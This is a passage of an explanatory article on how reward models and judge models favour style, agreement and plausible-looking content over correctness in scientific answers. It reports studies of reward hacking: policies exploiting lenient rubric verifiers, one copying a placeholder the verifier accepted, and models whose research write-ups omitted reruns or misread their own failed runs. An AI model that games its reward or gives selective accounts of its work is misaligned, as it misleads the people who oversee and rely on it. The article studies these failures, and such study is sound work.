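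When the suggestion was correct, the four newer models favoured answers that agreed with it in 84% to almost 100% of cases. Fein and colleagues could not remove harmful agreement without also losing some useful agreement or causing other problems. Judge models may be more prone to favouring agreeable answers than reward models are. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, the four reward models favoured agreeable answers no more than people did, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people.

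A reward model may also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Preference datasets contain many answers from a few model families, and if one family's answers usually win, a reward model can learn to recognise its phrasing. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers, calculated how probable each was under a given language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this relative probability with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for each reward model, those for some language models' styles reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. In science, this could put a chemist's terse but correct note at a disadvantage against a paragraph in the usual chatbot style. The evidence is weaker than for the other features, because nobody rewrote the answers to change only their style, and answers that are more probable under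 a particular model may also be better.

### When does a bias make answers wrong?

A bias affects the policy only if the policy can produce the favoured feature and gains reward for it. Even then, the bias does not necessarily make answers less correct. In the Schrödinger example, the extra clause raised the wrong answer's reward by 0.19. If it did the same for the correct answer, that answer would score 4.67, only 0.01 more than the wrong answer with the clause. Training would then make the policy wordier but have almost no effect on whether it wrote "superposition" or "entanglement".

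Once all of a policy's answers have the favoured style, the normal split is a better guide than the hard one. The 2026 Gemma model scored 60.6% in maths and 52.2% in code on the normal split, so it often failed to recognise the right answer even when the answers did not differ in style.

A correct answer can be long or heavily formatted, but it can't agree with a user's mistake or express certainty about an open question. A policy that learns to do either becomes less correct, and one that learns to be vague gives less information. Biases toward agreement, certainty and vagueness therefore seem more dangerous for scientific answers than the bias toward lists, although the bias toward lists is much stronger.

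An audit can also count a sensible preference as a bias. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, for which a full reply is correct and a refusal is wrong. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training data to counteract style bias, accuracy on the easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Conversely, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred an answer to one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting.

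Even a good benchmark score is weak evidence of what will happen in training. Some benchmarks contain the cues that an audit is supposed to rule out. *UNMASK* (2026) found that a didactic opening helps to identify the preferred answer in the maths part of RewardBench 2, and that Markdown headings do so in the factuality part. RM-Bench controls for style, and Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But they compared only four reward models, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

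In *R-Align* (2026), researchers trained one policy with each of two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests that included science, engineering and maths. The judges' benchmark scores did not predict this collapse.

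## Why are scientific questions more exposed than most?

A reward model's preference for headings or a confident tone does little harm if the judgements it learned from also contain a strong signal about correctness. Judgements about many everyday requests do, because people can check the result. For example, someone who asks for a shorter email can see whether the new version is shorter and still covers everything. The signal is often much weaker for scientific questions, for several reasons.

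### Few people can tell which answer is right

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, even with web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

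These figures allow a rough estimate of how such people would do as raters. Assuming each person either knew the answer or guessed at random, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Given one right and one wrong answer, non-experts would then pick the right one 56% of the time and experts 77%. The corresponding reward gaps are 0.24 and 1.19.

A gap of 0.24 is small compared with some stylistic preferences. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, for example, the preference for structured answers corresponds to a gap of 0.64. If the two effects simply add, a wrong answer with headings and lists would beat a plain right answer in about 60% of non-experts' comparisons, but in only 37% of experts'.

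The estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary science questions, because GPQA's questions are unusually hard for people outside the field. It also doesn't account for the explanations that come with a model's answers, which could help or mislead a rater.

AI models now do far better than either group of people. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that scores 96.3% still gets about seven questions wrong, and most readers could not identify them. For such a model, a non-expert's preference contains little information about which answer is right, and training on it could even teach the model to abandon right answers.

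### The test comes late or never

The best way to evaluate a research plan is to carry it out, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, consider this infeasible for training on open-ended questions. Medicine has no simulator accurate enough to replace a trial, and testing the flawed plans a model writes early in training would waste resources and raise ethical problems. Developers therefore have to reward plans for how good they look before anyone carries them out.

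Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how misleading that can be. They randomly assigned research ideas to 43 researchers, who had three months to carry them out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each idea was a new way of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote it up as a short paper.

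Fifty-eight expert reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. In an earlier study, similar reviewers had rated the same ideas before anyone had tested them.

| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
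| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the first round of reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

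Poor execution does not seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones.

The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see that some methods hardly beat a basic prompt, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with established alternatives. Some AI ideas also included impractical plans. One was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's output, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used a judge model instead to save time and money. Six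 AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did. Leaving out those six did not change the overall result, but they illustrate how an ambitious study can make a proposal look better, because reviewers rate the plan before anyone has to pay for the study.

Ratings given before execution mostly correlated only weakly with those given after. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The study covers one narrow kind of research and an old model that had not been trained to raise these ratings. It shows that the ratings would make a poor reward, but it does not measure how much damage a policy could do by optimising them.

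Waiting for the results of proposed research would be extremely expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to have ideas carried out, or about $2,660 per project. At that price, carrying out one idea for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data would cost about $88 million, and comparing ideas would at least double that. Most proposals are never tested, because nobody carries them out.

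### One wrong step can sink a long argument

A single mistake can make the conclusion of a long argument false even if every other sentence in it is true. If each step of a 30-step derivation independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 26% of such derivations contain an error. If a rater checks five steps at random and rejects any derivation with an error in those steps, 22% of the accepted derivations still contain an error. Experts do better because they know where mistakes tend to occur.

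The following invented answer estimates the Earth's average temperature from the sunlight it absorbs. It contains one error.

1. Sunlight reaches the Earth with an intensity of S = 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it.
2. The light falls on the half of the globe that faces the Sun, which has an area of 2πR². The Earth therefore absorbs 0.7 × S × 2πR².
3. The whole surface, with an area of 4πR², gives off heat. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law it radiates σT⁴ × 4πR², where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units.
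4. At a steady temperature these two amounts are equal. R cancels, which leaves T = (0.7S / 2σ)^(1/4) ≈ 303 K, or 30 °C.

The error is in step 2. Sunlight has its full intensity only where the Sun is directly overhead, and it spreads over more ground towards the edges of the lit half. In total, the Earth intercepts as much light as a flat disc of the same radius, with area πR². This correction gives 255 K, or −19 °C.

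A hurried rater would notice a missing conclusion, a slip in the arithmetic or a temperature of 3,000 K. The rater might also look up the intensity of sunlight, confirm that half a sphere has an area of 2πR² and see that R cancels. These details are all correct, but the answer wrongly multiplies the full intensity by that area and never states the assumption behind this step.

The rater could also compare the result with the Earth's actual average temperature of about 15 °C. The wrong answer would then look better, because it is 15 degrees above the actual temperature, while the correct answer is 34 degrees below it. A climate scientist would draw the opposite conclusion, because the calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect and so ought to give a temperature well below the real one.

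Errors of this kind also occur in research by current models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The percentage was accurate, and a reader unaware of the token budget would have had little reason to doubt the interpretation.

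### Marks of authority are cheap

Scientific writing is full of technical terms, equations and citations. In a careful researcher's paper, these are reasonable evidence of effort, because it takes years to learn the terms and hours to read the sources. A language model can produce them in seconds, whether or not there is any work behind them, but checking them takes as long as it always did. To check a citation, a rater has to find the paper and read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. Under a deadline, most raters will presumably let the citation stand, so a policy can gain reward from it even if the paper doesn't support the claim.

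Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe impressive write-ups of methods that achieved little. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better technique for training language models, and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human technique's gains after they adjusted for slower training and excluded what fell outside the task.

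Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both also described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. They barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye write that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a rater who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong. Owen and Bye consider the reruns probable reward hacking, but their experiment does not show which part of the models' training caused this behaviour.

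### Do judge models escape these limits?

Judge models avoid some of the limits of human raters. Their GPQA scores suggest that they can answer more science questions than any single rater, and they can check every line of a derivation without tiring. A strong judge model would probably catch the error in the temperature estimate, since the correct version is a standard textbook calculation.

AI reviewers can be strict. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The papers' authors reviewed the results and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew that AI agents had written the work, which may have made them harsher. But the agents had also obtained AI reviews through dozens of rounds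 of revision. None of those reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the flaws that the authors later found.

Rejecting two bad papers does not show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have done just as well. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A focus on technical validity helps find errors in a derivation but is less useful for deciding whether a study is worth doing. The paper also notes that the quality of judge models varies substantially between tasks, so developers need to compare their verdicts with human ones.

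Judge models also tend to favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce this self-preference and can make it worse.

Some evidence comes from scientific writing too. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, as summarised in Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs*, GPT-4 compared human and AI-written abstracts for 100 scientific papers and chose the AI-written version in 77% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the AI-written abstracts may have been clearer than the human ones.

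Self-preference matters for training because the judge is often closely related to the policy. Goel and colleagues, for example, used a frozen copy of the starting model to grade the research plans of the model they were training. Such a copy is likely to share the policy's misconceptions and accept the resulting errors. Their grader was partly protected because it used a rubric drawn from a published paper that the policy had no access to.

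A judge model can only predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, as the reviewers did when they first rated the research ideas. Like a human rater, a judge that reads only the report also cannot find a flaw that depends on information the report leaves out, such as the token budget or failed reruns.

### Answer keys, experts and later experiments

Much of science has answers that a program can check, from the yield of a reaction to the orbit of a satellite, unlike life advice or literary criticism. This is a strong argument that scientific questions with known answers are less exposed than most. GPQA, for example, has an answer key, so a developer who trains on such questions can use the key instead of raters' opinions. The same questions become risky if the developer rewards the solution that looks most convincing, so exposure depends on the reward as well as the subject.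 The argument does not extend to explanations and research plans, which have no key.

Developers can also hire experts. Si and colleagues paid $50 for each review, and reviewers took 53 minutes on average. At that price, one review for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost about $1.7 million, which a large developer could afford. The GPQA figures suggest that experts would judge correctness much more reliably than non-experts.

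Expert judgement of research is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the two committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second run of the process would have turned down about half of the papers that got in. More reviews per paper would average out random disagreement but not shared blind spots, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

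A model may train on thousands of plausible scientific proposals and go out of use before anyone has tested any of them. Experiments still protect science in the long run because they eventually correct many errors. A wrong prediction about a catalyst will fail in the laboratory, whereas nobody may ever find out that career advice was bad. Developers can use experimental results in later training, and Si and colleagues suggest building reward models from the outcomes of past research.

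Preference may be the best measure of some qualities. If an explanation is meant to be clear to beginners, then beginners are the right people to judge its clarity, although they may be unable to tell whether it is true. An imperfect judge can also be good enough to improve a model. Machine learning experts preferred the plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model to those from the starting model for 70% of research goals. But these experts, too, were rating plans that nobody had carried out.

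### Which scientific tasks are most exposed?

The table ranks scientific tasks from least to most exposed, assuming that developers use the best check they can afford during training.

| Task | Available check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical problems with a known answer | A program compares the final answer | Faulty reasoning reaches the right number |
| Code and data analysis | Tests, or running the analysis again | The code works but the set-up is flawed |
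| Long derivations in ordinary language | An expert or judge model checks each step | One wrong step goes unnoticed |
| Explanations of established science | Comparison with reference material | The judge shares a misconception, or the answer omits an exception |
| Reviews of disputed evidence | Reading the cited papers | The answer cites selectively, and experts disagree about the conclusion |
| Hypotheses and research proposals | Opinions about how promising they look | The idea fails when somebody tries it |

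The position of numerical problems in the table is based on what a program can check. Evidence from Si and colleagues directly supports the position of research proposals, although it comes from one field and concerns ratings, not training. The order of the four tasks in between is inferred from the causes of exposure, and derivations and explanations could well swap places. A derivation has more places where an error could go unnoticed, but each step is either valid or not, while an explanation can mislead without containing a false sentence. A proof in a formal language belongs near the top of the table because a program can check every step.

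Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involve judgement. This fits the ranking but does not confirm it, because a model can be bad at a task for reasons unrelated to its reward. A proper test would train the same policy on each kind of task and measure how far it can move before correctness starts to fall.

Many real answers combine several of these tasks. A proposal for a drug trial may include a dose calculation, an explanation of how the drug works, a review of earlier trials and a prediction that it will help patients. A program can check the dose, but a reward based on that check alone doesn't measure the quality of the prediction. If the developer adds a judge's overall impression to cover the rest, the policy can raise its reward by making the prediction more persuasive.

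## What happened when models were trained on scientific questions with judged rewards?

A few research groups have trained language models on open-ended scientific questions and then checked the results with stronger judge models, an answer key or human experts. The rewards came from judge models, which mostly graded each answer against a rubric. None of the groups trained on people's preferences between scientific answers, so their results apply to RLHF only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because in both cases a judge rewards what an answer seems to contain. But a rubric gives the judge a list of facts to look for, which a hurried human rater doesn't have, and judge models make different mistakes from people.

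### From a list of criteria to a number

In a rubric reward, each criterion has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The verifier decides whether each criterion holds (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and the reward is

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. The reward ranges from 0 to 1.

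Suppose a rubric on catalysis gives 5 points for saying that a catalyst lowers the activation energy, 3 for saying that it leaves the equilibrium unchanged, and −2 for claiming that the reaction uses the catalyst up. An answer that explains the activation energy but leaves out the equilibrium earns 5 points, plus 2 for avoiding the mistake, so its reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the verifier wrongly credits the missing point about equilibrium, the reward rises to 1. If the answer also claims that catalysts only work at high temperatures, the reward stays the same, because no criterion covers temperature.

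The verifier gave undeserved credit for equilibrium, an error that a better verifier would avoid. The rubric does not cover the false claim about temperature, so even a perfect verifier would not penalise it.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 science questions and, in separate runs, on about 12,500 medical ones. In each field they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else.

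A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the verifier's reward and the panel's comes from the grading, not the rubric. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its mistakes in science were giving credit wrongly (almost 20% of all criteria) rather than refusing it wrongly (about 4%). Developers use verifiers like GPT-4o-mini partly because it is much cheaper to run.

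With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's reward rose less. In science, the panel's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250 and then stayed at about 0.35. In medicine, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. By the panel's standard, the answers kept most of their improvement, whereas in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) the gold score on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, fell by 22 points. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together.

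To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
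| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the science run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously judged three quarters of the newly rewarded content to be missing. The true share may be higher, because this figure excludes criteria on which the panel disagreed.

The high starting value in science mostly reflects GPT-4o-mini's lenient grading. The untrained model met only about 30% of the criteria, so if a verifier wrongly credits another 20%, roughly two in five of its credits are wrong. Some of the later rise may also have happened without the policy exploiting the verifier, because random errors make up more of the new credits once a policy runs out of real improvements. But random errors would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

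Using a larger policy did not prevent the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Credit for things the answer does not say

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

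- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. An answer might say that a catalyst speeds up the forward reaction, for instance, when the criterion also requires the reverse reaction.
- In 35%, the verifier filled in something that the answer had left unsaid, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29%, the verifier accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim, much as a hurried examiner might accept "entropy" for "free energy".

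GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have written more and more answers of the kind that verifiers already tended to overrate, rather than discovering a special trick.

All three kinds of error favour answers that come close to a point without making it. A scientific explanation that mentions the right concepts but leaves out how they are connected could benefit from all three. Human raters who already know the subject may make similar mistakes, because they can easily fill in a missing step.

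### A stopping signal without a panel

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric for each question into the policy's prompt and sample 10 answers. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

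gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

The logarithms are averaged per token so that long answers do not dominate. The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the answers when given the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

This works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can see. Given the rubric, even the untrained model got 0.65 from the panel in science, about twice its score without the rubric and higher than the GPT-4o-mini run ever reached without it. The rubric-guided answers are therefore a high and fairly steady target.

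In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so under GPT-4o-mini it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

The practical benefit was small, however. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, while training until the training reward peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The panel's reward was so flat near its peak that overshooting did little harm. A stopping signal would be more useful in a run where quality collapses, but these runs do not show whether the gap would work there.

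### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

The panel's reward can rise only for things the rubric lists. To test whether the answers had improved overall, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel members compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the untrained model. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

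| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier came closest to winning half of its comparisons without the rubric, but it won only 37.6%. Its overall rating fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65 for the science model trained with GPT-4o-mini. The better verifier therefore prevented most of the decline in science.

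Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics is the cause. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a clear layout. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest rise was for disclaimers and other safety advice, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

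Such a rubric encourages long answers because its writer can list the facts that belong in an explanation, but not every false statement that might appear in one. A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" has limited effect because it is all or nothing. Once an answer contains one false claim, more false claims don't lower its score on that criterion, and each extra paragraph may still earn credit on others.

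The reward still depended partly on truth, though, because about half the weight was for specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Answers met 33.7% of these after training, up from 21.1%, so the trained model stated more of the right facts as well as more wrong ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the rubric contained more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how much of the rubric an answer met.

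The lower rating for factual correctness may therefore come largely from length. The rating scale counted errors per answer, with the lowest rating for five or more, so an answer three times as long would lose points even if each claim were as reliable as before. The judges also had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This rule makes sense for medical advice, because a patient may act on any false claim, but it puts the trained model's longer answers at a disadvantage. There is good evidence that these answers contained more errors, but much weaker evidence that the model's individual claims had become less reliable.

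Neither of the other warning signs revealed the decline. The self-internalization gap kept closing until the end of both GPT-OSS-120B runs, because it measures how closely the policy imitates answers written to fit the rubric. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose and then held steady. But without a rubric, the judges rated the trained model's answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower overall than the untrained model's (4.41 against 4.64). HealthBench's rubrics put 76% of their weight on presence, so they have some of the same weakness.

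### Three rewards for the same questions

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared three rewards and tested the results partly against an answer key. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned to imitate worked solutions, and trained it on 100,000 open-ended science questions with each reward. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, was the verifier for all three.

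The simplest reward was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. The second was a plain rubric, and the third combined a rubric with a heavily weighted check of the final answer. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained models on 100,000 questions that a program could mark. They tested the models on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, and on an open-ended version without the answer options, which a judge model marked.

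| Training | GPQA Diamond | Open-ended version |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Plain rubric | 48.7% | 18.7% |
| Rubric with weighted final answer | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| Questions marked by a program | 52.4% | 20.8% |
| Program-marked questions plus 53,000 open-ended ones | 54.2% | 24.9% |

Training with the yes-or-no verdict as the reward made the model worse on both tests. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell by 4.8 points, or about ten of the 198 questions. That test is scored against an answer key, so the drop does not depend on a judge's opinion. It occurred even though the verifier could see a reference answer for every training question.

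An early run with this reward failed more dramatically. The prompt asked the model to end with its final answer in a box, with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. The model learned to copy the placeholder into the box, and the verifier accepted it. The verifier's written reasoning described a full answer that was not in the box, in one case repeating the reference answer word for word. The model was producing little except placeholders before it had gone through the 100,000 questions once.

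Chen and colleagues told the verifier to reject placeholders, and the table gives the scores after this correction. The verifier was still unreliable. It rejected a correct definition of leiomyoma, a benign tumour of smooth muscle, because it didn't mention where these tumours usually occur. It accepted an answer about low haemoglobin that, by the researchers' count, covered only one of the four causes in the reference. Anybody who read the outputs would have noticed the placeholders. The later decline is more worrying for developers because it had no such obvious sign and the average reward was high.

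The plain rubric avoided this decline but brought little improvement. Within 100 training steps, the average response grew beyond 8,192 tokens, while responses from the model trained on questions marked by a program stayed around 6,300. Chen and colleagues saw the model collect partial credit on many criteria instead of solving the problem. Most of its answers also received middling rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for the rubric with a weighted final answer. When rewards are that close together, a few mistakes by the verifier can easily change which answer ranks highest.

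### How much does the correctness term weigh?

In the rubric with a weighted final answer, the final answer has a weight of 4, each essential criterion 1, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall 0.9. One of Chen and colleagues' example questions, about archosaurs (the group that includes birds and crocodiles), has four essential criteria, four important ones, two optional ones and four pitfalls. Their weights add up to 11, so the final answer accounts for 4/15, or 27%, of the reward.

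The correctness term is much larger than any single criterion but makes up well under half of the total reward. An answer that met every criterion but reached the wrong conclusion would still get a reward of 0.73. Chen and colleagues mention an optional rule that would close this loophole by generally keeping the reward below 0.5 unless the final answer is right. An answer with a wrong conclusion will usually miss some essential criteria too.

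The archosaur question also shows how a mistake can get into a rubric. It asks which "plesiomorphies" distinguish archosaurs from other reptiles. A plesiomorphy is a trait that a group inherited from earlier ancestors, so relatives outside the group tend to have it too. A new trait that sets a group apart is a synapomorphy. The question uses the wrong term, the reference answer repeats the mistake, and an essential criterion requires the model to explain why the distinguishing traits count as plesiomorphies. A model that corrected the mistake would risk losing reward. OpenAI's o3 wrote the rubrics for more than half a million such questions, so no person could have checked them all.

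The open-ended scores need some caution because Chen and colleagues report different figures elsewhere. They list 24.6% instead of 16.3% for what appears to be the same starting model, and 30.4% instead of 20.8% after training on program-marked questions. If 24.6% is the right starting point, the 23.6% from the weighted rubric is no improvement. The GPQA Diamond scores are the better guide because they agree in both places. They rose 3.3 points with the weighted rubric and 1.2 with the plain rubric, which is too little to rule out chance in a single run.

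### Research plans that experts preferred

Rubric training went better when Goel and colleagues taught Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. A copy of the starting model graded each plan against ten criteria. A criterion counted only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as overlooked flaws, vague details and unnecessary cost. A plan of more than 750 words lost one point, as much as it could gain by meeting every criterion.

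The 70% preference for the trained model's plans came from 25 machine learning experts, who compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. When all three agreed, they preferred the plan from after training for 31 goals and the plan from before training for 2. The average rating rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

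| Criterion | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence in these studies that a judged reward can improve scientific work, according to experts in the field. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which plan would lead to better results. The lower feasibility ratings are a reason to doubt their predictions, because impractical steps can make a plan look better on paper, as in Si and colleagues' experiment.

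Goel and colleagues also took the trained model's plans from step 100, early in training. After about step 120, the grader's scores for the machine learning plans kept rising, but those from an outside judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader also gave later plans higher scores for cost-effectiveness, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave them lower ones. The experts therefore saw none of the plans that the model wrote after the scores diverged.

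They also trained models on goals from medical papers and from arXiv, a repository of research preprints. When three leading models graded plans against the rubrics, the trained models showed relative improvements of 12–22% over their starting point, depending on the field. The improvement was less clear when the same three judges chose between whole plans, following instructions like those given to the human experts.

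| Judge | Machine learning | arXiv | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

The percentages show how often each judge preferred the trained model's plan. Claude 4 Sonnet preferred the original model's plans in more than 70% of the arXiv and medical comparisons. But it is not a reliable judge, since it agreed with the majority of human experts only 50% of the time on the machine learning plans, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking. This low agreement also raises doubts about when training was stopped, because Goel and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet's rubric scores to decide. No human experts compared the arXiv or medical plans, so it is unclear whether training improved them.

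Several differences could explain why these experts liked the trained model's output while Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did not, though nobody has tested them one at a time. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans and asked the grader to look for flaws within each criterion. They also stopped training after 100 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for more than 450. A research plan also contains fewer factual claims than a medical answer, so adding detail is less likely to add errors.

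### Adding a known bias to the judge

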